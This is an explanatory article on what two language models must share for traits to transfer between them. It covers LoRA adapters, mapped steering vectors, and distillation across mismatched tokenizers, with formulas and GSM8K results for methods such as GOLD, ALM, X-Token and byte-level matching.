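# Compatibility barriers to transferring traits between language models

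## What two language models must share for a trait to pass between them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Training gives each model traits, including preferences, a writing style, skills such as solving equations, and sometimes behaviours that its developers neither intended nor noticed. Developers often want to move a trait from one model to another because training is expensive and a new or small model may lack something an old or large one has. A compatibility barrier is a difference between two models that blocks this transfer or makes it harder.

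Whether a difference between two models prevents a transfer depends on the transfer method. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone whose language model has learned how its owner tags films. When the vendor ships a new model with fewer layers and a larger vocabulary, the file that stores the owner's habits doesn't fit it. But the old model can still label films, and the new one can train on those labels.

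### From a sentence to the next token

A tokenizer is the rule that cuts text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives the example of "Hello world!", which becomes the tokens "Hello", "world" and "!", numbered 7592, 2088 and 999. These numbers have no meaning outside that vocabulary, and vocabularies differ a good deal. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini has 32,064 tokens, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has 151,936, and its successor Qwen3.5-2B has 248,320. Tokenizers also cut text in different places. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) points out that "201" is one token for Meta's Llama 3.2 and three tokens, "2", "0" and "1", for Qwen3.

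Each token number selects one row of a large table, the embedding matrix, and from here on the model works with vectors, one per token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a running sum. Every layer has an attention block, which gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own. Both add their results to the vector already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted, layer $\ell$ computes

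$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The activation at layer $\ell$ is a vector $h_\ell$, typically with a few thousand entries. Attention mixes information from "Hello" into the activation for "world", so that activation soon depends on both words.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final activation by another matrix, the unembedding, and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

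$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Qwen3-1.7B computes 151,936 logits for each new token.

### Relatives and strangers

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. Their random values before training are called the initialization. Pretraining then adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes this stage as teaching general capacities such as language use and world knowledge. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them on narrower data, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

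A base model and everything derived from its weights form a lineage. Models in the same lineage are relatives, and models initialized separately are strangers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, counting two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Two fine-tuned versions of the same model are relatives, as are Llama 3.1-8B and the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta initialized with pruned layers of the larger model.

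Models related in this way keep lasting similarities in their weights. Zhu and colleagues ran statistical tests on all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. They also identified Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The weights of unrelated models don't correspond in this way, even when their architectures are identical, because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged.

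### Four routes for a trait

A trait affects a model's weights, activations, output probabilities and text, and any of these can be used to transfer the trait to a second model.

| Route | What passes across | What the two models must share |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Weight matrices, or a change to them | Matrix shapes and coordinates |
| Mapped activations | A direction among the activations | A usable map between their activations |
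| Matched probabilities | Next-token probabilities at each position | Vocabulary and token boundaries |
| Generated text | Ordinary text | Only text that both can read |

#### Copied weights

Copying a whole model copies all its traits, which is rarely the aim. The more useful operation is to copy only the change that fine-tuning made. The standard compact form of such a change is the LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. They leave a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ untouched and train a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

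$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. In GPT-3 the activations have 12,288 entries, and a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 update to it needs 98,304. By adapting two kinds of attention matrices at this rank, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can add $BA$ to the weights permanently, or subtract it later and add a different adapter.

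The adapter's update $BA$ can be added to the weight matrix $W_0$ only if both have the same shape, so a wider or narrower model cannot take the adapter. Equal shapes are not sufficient, because training fitted $A$ to the directions in which one particular base model's inputs vary, and $B$ to the directions that its later layers use. In a different model of the same size, those directions represent other things, so the addition runs without an error message but the trait is lost. Further training of the same base model can also make the adapter fit poorly, as Chen and colleagues observed when they copied adapters between two versions of one model.

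#### Mapped activations

Some traits correspond to a direction in the activations. To find one, a researcher collects responses that show the trait and responses that do not, records the activations at a chosen layer and averages the differences. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this for altruism in the model Qwen 2.5-7B, with the formula

$$v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(P_i - N_i\right)$$

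where $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the activations for the $i$-th altruistic and non-altruistic response. A second model rated every response from 0 to 100, and the set $S$ keeps only the pairs that fell on opposite sides of 50. The result is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes pushes its behaviour towards the trait, with no change to the weights.

Such a vector is a list of numbers in one model's coordinates. Another model's activations may have a different length, and even at equal length the axes do not correspond. The usual remedy is a linear map. Researchers run the same texts through models A and B, stack A's activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and B's as the rows of $Y$, and look for the matrix $M$ that makes $\lVert XM - Y \rVert^2$ as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the least-squares solution

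$$M = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

*ConTrans* (2024) computes its map in this way from 2,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use ridge regression, which penalizes large entries to stabilize the solution, and also fit a constant offset $b$. The offset does not affect steering because it cancels out. If an activation $x$ maps to $xM + b$, then $x + v$ maps to $xM + vM + b$, and the difference is $vM$, which is the steering vector for model B.

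The map can be rectangular, so the two models may differ in width. What else they must share is less clear. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that such maps exist between models that share a tokenizer and training data. Sadeghi and Becker worked with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which have different tokenizers. They compared only the activations at the last token of each text, so the other tokens did not have to line up. Least squares produces a matrix for any two models, however badly they match, and even a close fit on general text does not guarantee that a particular trait will transfer. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral sentences, so the fitting data did not include the concept in question. A direction mapped from one model to the other therefore works only to the extent that the map happens to match how the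 two models encode that concept.

#### Matched probabilities

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) explained why this can work where copying weights fails. They wrote that a network's knowledge can be seen as a mapping from inputs to outputs, though people tend to identify it with the weights. A network with a very different architecture can learn the same mapping.

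The teacher's output can serve as a hard label, meaning only the answer it chose, or as a soft label, meaning the probabilities it gave to every possible answer. Hinton and colleagues use the example of an image classifier that sees a BMW. It has a tiny chance of mistaking the car for a garbage truck and a far tinier one of mistaking it for a carrot, and the ratio between the two reveals how the classifier groups things. To train on soft labels, the developer minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student at each position in the text:

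$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \parallel p_S) = \sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The divergence is a sum over the vocabulary, and the training loss averages it over positions. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose that after "Hello" the teacher gives probability 0.7 to "world", 0.2 to "there" and 0.1 to "!", while the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is then about 0.085. Training on the hard label "world" would raise the student's probability for "world" but give no information about the relative probabilities of "there" and "!".

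Hinton and colleagues trained a student to recognize handwritten digits from a teacher's soft labels, after removing every image of a 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits. This was a small image classifier with ten categories, far from a language model, but it shows that soft labels can transmit information absent from the examples themselves.

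If the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote, its first unusual mistake takes it into territory the training never covered. On-policy distillation avoids this: the student writes the text, and the teacher scores each token $y_t$ by

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t) - \log p_S(y_t)$$

with both probabilities conditional on the same preceding text. Training makes a token likelier where $A_t$ is positive and less likely where it is negative. On average this reduces the KL divergence with the roles of the two models reversed, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S \parallel p_T)$. Thinking Machines Lab compares it to a chess teacher who grades each of the novice's own moves, where ordinary distillation is more like watching a grandmaster play.

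The method takes little compute. According to Qwen team figures that the lab reproduces, it brought a model to 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning from a similar start took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6%. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted the method.

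*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes versions of distillation that compare the full vocabulary, only the student's most likely tokens, or just the token the student wrote. All of them compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for the same token at the same position, so the models can differ in architecture and initialization, but different tokenizers cause problems. For example, a Llama student writes "201" as one token, while a Qwen teacher has no token for "201" and needs three. There are ways to align the two tokenizations, but each loses some information.

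#### Generated text

The last route uses only the text the teacher wrote. The student tokenizes this text with its own tokenizer and trains on it as on any other text. Chen and colleagues call the text "the interface between the two vocabularies". Niu and colleagues describe this as the mainstream practice when teacher and student come from different model families. It requires no access to the teacher's weights or logits, so a chat account is enough.

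Companies have used distillation on a large scale between unrelated models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to improve their own models. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes Chinese organizations training models on the output of American ones. These counts measure the scale of the effort but not how much capability the student models gained. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

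Still, a model with any tokenizer, shape or ancestry can learn a trait through this kind of imitation if the trait shows in the text, given enough examples and the capacity to learn from them. Compatibility barriers therefore concern the other three routes, which can require fewer resources or carry more detail, and traits that a reader would not find in the text. In subliminal learning, for example, a student model acquires its teacher's preference from lists of numbers that seem unrelated to it.

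## Distilling a teacher into a student with a different tokenizer

A teacher's probabilities carry more detail than its text, so developers would like to match them even when teacher and student come from different families. For example, Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B solves 5.7% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The larger Llama-3.2-3B has the same tokenizer and could teach it directly, but it solved only 24.9% when Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA tested it. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which each have their own tokenizer, solved 84.6% and 82.7%.

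### Vocabulary mismatch and segmentation mismatch

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same token after the same text. When the models use different tokenizers, their tokens differ, and so do the texts that precede each prediction.

The tokens differ because the two models have different vocabularies. Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) found in *CSD* that Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 share 108,581 tokens, which is 85% of Llama's vocabulary and 72% of Qwen's. Google's Gemma 3 has a vocabulary twice the size of Llama's, and only 36% of it has a counterpart in Qwen3. The teacher's output has no probability for a token outside the overlap, such as Llama's "201".

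The text before a given token position can differ between the two models because their tokenizers split text in different places. Llama splits "=201+5" into "=", "201", "+" and "5", while Qwen splits it into "=", "2", "0", "1", "+" and "5". At the third position, Llama should predict "+" after "=201", while Qwen should predict "0" after "=2". If Qwen were the teacher, a loss that compared the models position by position would train Llama to predict "0" after "=201".

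Segmentation is easier to repair. Most methods look for places where both tokenizers have a boundary and treat the tokens between two such places as one chunk, so that "201" is matched with "2, 0, 1". Sreenivas and colleagues find the chunks with a dynamic programming algorithm that scores possible pairings of the two sequences. It gives 3 points for two matching tokens and 1.5 points per token when one token matches several, and it subtracts 1.5 for leaving a token unpaired. Being able to leave a token unpaired is important because Llama's tokenizer puts a start marker before every text and Qwen's doesn't. A simpler matcher in Hugging Face's training software ends a chunk only when the two decoded strings are equal. The extra marker means they never are, so the matcher puts the whole text into one chunk.

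Within a chunk, the chain rule gives the teacher's probability for the whole string:

$$p_T(\text{201}) = p_T(\text{2})\; p_T(\text{0} \mid \text{2})\; p_T(\text{1} \mid \text{20})$$

If the three factors are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the teacher gives "201" a probability of 0.36. The same run also gives a probability for "202", because the teacher computed a full distribution after "20". A probability for "315" would require another run, because the teacher's input did not include "31". The methods below differ largely in how they handle alternatives like "202" and "315".

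Chunks of unequal length are rare. Yang and colleagues found that they make up 1.8% of chunks for Qwen and Llama and 9.5% for Qwen and Gemma. In arithmetic, however, they occur at the numbers.

### Matching by rank and by shared strings

Universal Logit Distillation (ULD) ignores what the tokens are. Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, sort the teacher's probabilities from largest to smallest, sort the student's in the same way, pad the shorter list with zeros and add up the differences:

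$$L_{\text{ULD}} = \sum_i \left| p_S^{(i)} - p_T^{(i)} \right|$$

Here $(i)$ is the rank. The formula comes from optimal transport, which finds the minimum cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. Moving it between similar items normally costs less, but Boizard and colleagues had no measure of similarity between tokens from two vocabularies, so they set every cost to 1. If the teacher gives 0.7 to "2" and 0.3 to "3", and the student gives 0.7 to an opening bracket and 0.3 to "x", the loss is zero. ULD preserves only how confident the teacher is and how its uncertainty is spread. The original version also compared positions by index, which leaves the segmentation mismatch in place. Later comparisons run ULD on aligned chunks.

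General On-Policy Logit Distillation (GOLD), which a Hugging Face team published in 2025, keeps the identity of tokens where it can. It uses the KL divergence for tokens whose strings appear in both vocabularies and compares the rest by rank. This improves distillation with some pairs of models but harms it with a Qwen teacher and a Llama student.

The reason is that Llama's vocabulary has a token for each of the 100 two-digit and 1,000 three-digit numerals, while Qwen3 splits every number into single digits, so all 1,100 tokens end up in the remainder. They make up less than 1% of Llama's vocabulary but are common in word problems. Yang and colleagues counted the token "10" alone 1,228 times in the reference solutions to GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

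Sreenivas and colleagues prove that GOLD's KL term lowers the probability of every such token. The term contains the logarithm of the student's probability for each shared token $s$, and softmax makes this depend on all the logits:

$$\log p_S(s) = z_s - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

An unmatched token $j$ has no entry of its own in the loss, but its logit $z_j$ is part of the sum. Differentiating the loss gives

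$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_S(j)\, M$$

where $M$ is the total probability that the teacher gives to shared tokens. This is never negative, so gradient descent lowers $z_j$ at every step, even where token $j$ is the correct answer. Suppose the student gives "201" a probability of 0.4 just where "201" comes next. The teacher has nearly all its probability on single digits, which both vocabularies contain, so $M$ is close to 1 and the derivative is about 0.4. Meanwhile the teacher's high probability for "2" raises the student's probability for "2" alone, a token that Llama's tokenizer would not produce there. The ranked part of the loss adds noise, since it compares the probability of "201" with that of whatever leftover teacher token has the same rank.

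The Llama student solved 5.7% of GSM8K problems before further training. After 30,000 training steps with GOLD and the Qwen teacher, it solved 2.6%. The same further training without a teacher raised its score from 5.7% to 10.3%.

### One number per chunk

Approximate likelihood matching (ALM) avoids the problem by comparing whole chunks. Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, treat each chunk as an event with two outcomes: either the text continues with this string or it continues with something else. If the teacher gives the string probability $q$ and the student gives it $p$, the loss for the chunk is, with KL as the divergence,

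$$q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

They also rescale the probabilities with a temperature, which this formula leaves out. For $q = 0.36$ and $p = 0.2$, the loss is about 0.07, and training raises the student's probability for "201" even though the teacher needed three tokens for it.

ALM transmits much less information than ordinary distillation. When the teacher and student share a tokenizer, ordinary distillation can compare one number for each vocabulary entry, often more than 100,000 at each position, while ALM compares one number per chunk. To make up for this, Minixhofer and colleagues sometimes add a second loss that brings the student's activations closer to the teacher's through a learned projection.

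The chunk probabilities can also be misleading. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give the example of a Llama 3 teacher given the text "111+11=12". The sum is 122, so the next character should be "2". But Llama's tokenizer has a single token for "122" and would never produce "12" followed by "2", so the teacher never outputs "2" here. A byte-level student would learn from this that the correct digit is wrong. This effect is called tokenization bias. Minixhofer and colleagues reduce it by multiplying a chunk's probability by the probability that the next token begins with a space or another boundary character. This rules out the case where the chunk is only the beginning of a longer token.

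One test of ALM used OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a mathematics specialist, as the teacher and Gemma 2 2B as the student. Trained with both ALM and ordinary next-token prediction, the student solved 70.2% of GSM8K. Ordinary training on the same text, without the teacher's probabilities, reached 67.2%, and two older cross-tokenizer methods scored lower still. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the student scored 36.4% with ALM and 36.2% without it, so the teacher's probabilities made almost no difference. The teacher scored 88.9% on GSM8K and 60.2% on MATH.

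### Projecting one vocabulary onto another

Sreenivas and colleagues' X-Token returns to full distributions and fixes the step where GOLD fails. It translates the student's distribution into the teacher's vocabulary using a matrix $W$ with one row per student token and one column per teacher token. A student token with an exact counterpart gets a 1 in that column. X-Token splits the text of any other token with the teacher's tokenizer and gives each piece a tenth of the weight of the one before. The row for "201" has 0.901 for "2", 0.090 for "0" and 0.009 for "1". The first piece gets most of the weight because it is the one the teacher predicts directly from the preceding text. Each row keeps at most four entries, so the matrix takes up less than 5 megabytes.

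The P-KL loss multiplies the student's distribution by this matrix and compares the result with the teacher's:

$$\tilde p_S(t) = \sum_s W_{st}\, p_S(s), \qquad L = \mathrm{KL}(p_T \parallel \tilde p_S)$$

In practice, both distributions cover only the teacher's 8,192 most likely tokens and are normalized over them. Suppose the student gives 0.5 to "201", 0.3 to "250" and 0.2 to "7". After projection, "2" has a probability of 0.72, "7" has 0.2, and the other digits share the small remainder. If the teacher gives "2" a probability of 0.9, training raises both "201" and "250", whereas GOLD would have lowered them. But the loss hardly distinguishes between the two, because the teacher's prediction at this position covers only the first digit. Llama has 111 numerals that begin with 2, and the student has to learn which is right mainly from the ordinary next-token loss, which X-Token also uses.

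A second loss, H-KL, separates shared tokens from the rest as GOLD does, but counts more pairs as shared. For example, Llama's token "Hundreds" corresponds to two tokens in the teacher's vocabulary, "Hund" and "reds", and H-KL pairs it with "Hund". Sreenivas and colleagues compared the losses after 5,000 training steps. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems the students solved, and each column heading names the teacher and student.

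| Loss | Qwen to Llama | Qwen to OLMo | Phi to Llama | Qwen to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULD | 9.40 | 31.61 | 10.54 | 1.29 |
| GOLD | 1.97 | 4.09 | 12.81 | 6.22 |
| ALM | 8.57 | – | 11.68 | 2.73 |
| X-Token, P-KL | 10.46 | 32.83 | – | 6.22 |
| X-Token, H-KL | – | 3.79 | 12.89 | 6.52 |

The most striking result came from OLMo-2-1B, a student from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored 4.09% with GOLD and 32.83% with P-KL. Sreenivas and colleagues attribute this gap to the same failure on numerals. Yet ULD, which ignores the identity of every token, reached 31.61%. Nearly all of the 29-point gap therefore comes from damage done by GOLD, and the projection itself added only about one point over ULD. The comparison includes no score for OLMo before distillation, so we can't tell from it how much the student learned from the teacher.

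The best loss depends on the pair of tokenizers. Phi-4-mini has all 1,100 of Llama's numerals as single tokens, so GOLD's division does no harm there, and comparing identical tokens directly is sharper than P-KL's blend. After 30,000 steps with Qwen as the teacher, the Llama student averaged 38.9 over five tests with P-KL and 35.3 with H-KL. With Phi as the teacher, it averaged 37.5 with P-KL and 39.2 with H-KL. Sreenivas and colleagues choose between the two losses with an audit, which requires knowing in advance which tokens matter for the task. They count how many of those tokens have an exact counterpart and use P-KL if counterparts are missing. P-KL takes 27% more computing time per step than ordinary distillation, and H-KL takes 50% more.

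In a later paper by an overlapping team, Yang and colleagues found that the loss selected by the audit did badly for one pair of models. With Phi as the teacher and Gemma as the student, the audit selected P-KL, but the student then solved only 1.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 10.8% after the same training without a teacher. They didn't try H-KL on this pair, but GOLD, which H-KL builds on, did no better, at 1.4%. P-KL may have failed because the mismatch is reversed for this pair. Phi has a token for "12" and Gemma doesn't, and the matrix can split a student token into several teacher tokens but can't join several student tokens into one.

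Their own method, common-support distillation, is meant to need no such choice. It builds a list of strings whose probability both models can supply. For the chunk "201" against "2, 0, 1", it holds the teacher's first two digits fixed and varies the last, which gives ten strings from "200" to "209". The student has one token for each, and the chain rule supplies the teacher's probability. Everything else goes into one residual event, so that both distributions still add up to one. The residual also removes the fault in GOLD's loss. With KL as the divergence, the derivative for an unmatched logit becomes

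$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_S(j)\left(1 - \frac{r_T}{r_S}\right)$$

where $r_T$ and $r_S$ are the teacher's and the student's residual probabilities. Training lowers unmatched tokens if the student gives them too much probability as a group and raises them if it gives them too little.

With the Qwen teacher, common-support distillation brought the Llama student to 21.3% on GSM8K, compared with 15.7% for P-KL, 16.1% for ALM and 14.7% without a teacher. With Phi and Gemma it reached 15.6%. In the same experiments, GOLD scored 11.7% with Qwen and Llama, while the earlier paper reported 2.6% for the same models and number of steps. Yang and colleagues changed the alignment, the divergence and some training settings. GOLD again did worse than training without a teacher, so the failure on numerals is real, but its size depends a good deal on such details.

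### Bytes as common ground

Every token in either vocabulary stands for a string of bytes, the units computers use to store text. A digit or an unaccented letter is one byte. Two tokenizers may split a text differently, but the bytes are the same.

*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts the teacher's token probabilities into byte probabilities. The probability that the next byte is "2" is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with "2". For later bytes, the method adds up the probabilities of the token sequences that could produce the text so far, using a search that drops unlikely sequences to limit the computation. Converting the byte probabilities into probabilities for the student's tokens would require a separate value for each of 30,000 to 250,000 vocabulary entries at every position. Singh and colleagues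 instead give the student a second output layer that predicts up to ten bytes at once. They train it on the teacher's byte probabilities and remove it afterwards.

Their test used the same teacher and student families as Minixhofer and colleagues did, the mathematics specialist and Gemma 2 2B. The student solved 62.6% of GSM8K with their method, 61.6% with ALM and 59.3% after ordinary training on text, each with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. On MATH, it scored higher after ordinary training (22.4%) than with their method (20.1%).

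Byte-Prefix Marginalization, which Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, introduced, needs no extra output layer. It rewrites the teacher's distribution in the student's vocabulary by means of a fixed map $\varphi$. For each teacher token $w$, the map selects the longest student token whose bytes form the beginning of $w$. The new target $t(u)$ for a student token $u$ is the total probability of the teacher tokens that map to it:

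$$t(u) = \sum_{w\,:\,\varphi(w) = u} p_T(w)$$

Wang and colleagues illustrate the map with a small vocabulary in which the student lacks the tokens "then" and "they":

| Teacher token | Teacher's probability | Student token under the map |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.38 | the |
| then | 0.22 | the |
| they | 0.12 | the |
| a | 0.10 | a |
| an | 0.08 | an |
| tokens with no match | 0.10 | none (residual) |

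The student's target is 0.72 for "the", 0.10 for "a", 0.08 for "an" and 0.10 for the residual. A method that kept only the shared tokens would discard 44% of the teacher's probability. If the text continues with "then", the student writes it as "the" and "n". At the second token, the student is partway through a teacher token, so the method considers only teacher tokens that begin with "the" and divides their probabilities by their total, 0.72. The target is 0.22/0.72, or about 0.31, for "n" and about 0.17 for "y". The teacher token "the" has no bytes left, so its share, about 0.53, goes to the residual.

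The map fails when one student token covers several teacher tokens. The student in Wang and colleagues' experiments has a single token that closes its private reasoning before the answer, and one teacher needs three tokens for the same string. No single teacher token begins with the whole string, so the map would assign it almost no probability and train the student never to stop reasoning. In these cases the method uses the chain rule, multiplying the teacher's probabilities for each part. If the three parts have probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the target is about 0.60. Such cases, together with positions the method has to leave out, make up less than 1% of the training data. For the rest, Wang and colleagues prove that the target is exact, assuming the student's tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits. Real tokenizers build tokens by a fixed order of merges and occasionally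 take a shorter one.

Phan and colleagues do not rely on this assumption. They work with the merges directly and compute the exact probability that the teacher assigns to any token sequence from another tokenizer. If the student's vocabulary consists of the teacher's earliest merges, each new token takes a fixed number of teacher evaluations. For arbitrary vocabularies the exact procedure is too slow in practice, so they use a faster approximation. They report that it improves GSM8K scores by over two points compared with earlier methods.

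Wang and colleagues tested their method on-policy, using text the student wrote. The student was always Qwen3.5-2B, and the 20,000 training prompts were half mathematics and half programming. The scores are averages over six tests in these two fields.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | Student after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4 | 24.7 | 39.0 | 33.5% |
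| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0 | 24.7 | 41.5 | 43.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4 | 24.7 | 38.7 | 34.4% |

The strongest rival method for each teacher closed between 20% and 27% of the gap. Part of the lead over these rivals comes from the choice of divergence. Wang and colleagues tried three divergences and report results for the best, forward KL. With their default divergence, the student still beat the strongest rival for every teacher, but only by 35.8 to 35.3 for Qwen3-32B. That rival, SimCT, compares only short strings that both tokenizers can express. For GLM-Z1-9B, the strongest rival was plain training on the teacher's text, which scored 34.9, higher than both ULD and GOLD.

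In the second half of one training run with the GLM teacher, the share of the student's programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%, while its mathematics stayed stable. The programs were still valid Python, but 84% had errors in block indentation, which determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition. Tokenizers have separate tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths. At these positions the teacher's probabilities partly reflect how its own tokenizer divides up the spaces, and the method passed this on to the student as if it were a preference about indentation. When Wang and colleagues excluded tokens made up only of spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code, the collapse disappeared. Excluding the same number of random positions didn't prevent it. None of the cruder methods showed this collapse, which happened because this method matched the teacher's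 probabilities so exactly.

### Consistency across tasks

Singh and colleagues are sceptical of the whole field, including their own method, and write that "consistent improvements across all tasks and benchmarks remain elusive". For their strongest evidence, they gave Llama 3.2 3B the tokenizer of Qwen2 and trained the changed model to imitate the original. With their byte method, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 60.5 to 58.3, but its score on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows formatting instructions, fell from 66.3 to 30.6. With an older method based on the spelling of tokens, the model scored 62.8 on IFEval. ALM scored highest on four of the seven tests.

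The papers by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, which appeared later in 2026, each report that their own method had the best average for every pair of models they tried, though other methods won some individual tests. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, plain training on text beat Byte-Prefix Marginalization on two of the three programming tests. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to teach an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, their method had the better average, but ALM scored higher on GSM8K, 79.8% to 76.5%. In each of these papers, the researchers who proposed a method also ran the rival methods, and GOLD's two very different scores are a reason to treat such comparisons with some caution.

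### Tokenizer or student size

All these students still perform far worse than their teachers. The gap may come from the different tokenizer, the students' small size, or the short training.

Across Wang and colleagues' three teachers, tokenizer distance did not predict how much of the gap was closed. Qwen3-32B's tokens match the student's one to one at 99.65% of positions, yet this pair closed the smallest share. MiniMax-M2.7, whose segmentation differs most from the student's, did slightly better. GLM-Z1-9B did best with less than a third of Qwen3-32B's parameters, so teacher size may predict the result. This evidence is weak because there are only three teachers and they also differ in skill and style. The experiment also includes no teacher with exactly the student's tokenizer.

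Yang and colleagues did test a pair with a shared tokenizer. When Llama-3.2-3B taught Llama-3.2-1B, the student's average over five tests rose from 26.2 to 31.0, closing 36% of the gap to the teacher's 39.6. The same training without a teacher reached 30.8, so most of the gain came from the additional text. With different tokenizers, common-support distillation brought the student to 33.8 with the Qwen teacher and 35.8 with Phi. These stronger teachers produced better students despite the tokenizer mismatch, although the students closed only 20% and 28% of a much larger gap. Student size seems to matter too. When the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the student closed 44% of the gap on four tests, even though it trained for only 2,000 steps.

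Minixhofer and colleagues come closest to isolating the tokenizer's effect, because one of their experiments uses the same model as teacher and student. They replaced the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 3B with that of Qwen2 and used ALM to restore the original behaviour. The average score over seven tests fell from 59.3 to 58.6. For Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 58.0 to 55.1. These losses are small compared with the gaps of around 40 points between Wang and colleagues' teachers and their student. The experiment understates the difficulty in one respect, because the student starts with the teacher's own weights in all its inner layers. Still, the evidence suggests that size and training account for most of the remaining gap. The tokenizer mismatch causes problems in particular places, such as numerals, indentation and the end of the reasoning.

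### Replacing the student's vocabulary

The same experiment suggests another solution, which is to give the student the teacher's tokenizer so that ordinary distillation works without translation. TokAlign (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) takes this approach. As Sreenivas and colleagues describe it, the method matches the token IDs of the two vocabularies, replaces the student's vocabulary and then fine-tunes the adapted model.

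Replacing the tokenizer changes the embedding and unembedding matrices. Tokens that exist in both vocabularies can keep their old vectors. Singh and colleagues start each new token with the average of the vectors of the old tokens that make up its text. Training then has to restore what the change disturbed, and how much it can restore depends on how different the new tokenizer is. When Minixhofer and colleagues changed Llama 3.2 3B from tokens to single bytes, its average score fell from 59.3 to 53.5 even with the better of their two training recipes. Even switching to the Qwen2 tokenizer lowered its score on the Chinese part of the exam collection AGIEval from 40.2 to 33.3.

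Besides helping with distillation, a shared vocabulary lets developers combine models' predictions. Minixhofer and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the Qwen2 tokenizer, then averaged their next-token probabilities with those of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Together, the three models scored 60.8, higher than any of them alone. But changing the student's tokenizer also requires changing everything built around the old one. Developers who can't accept that can use X-Token or common-support distillation, which leave the student's tokenizer and architecture unchanged.

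## Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks

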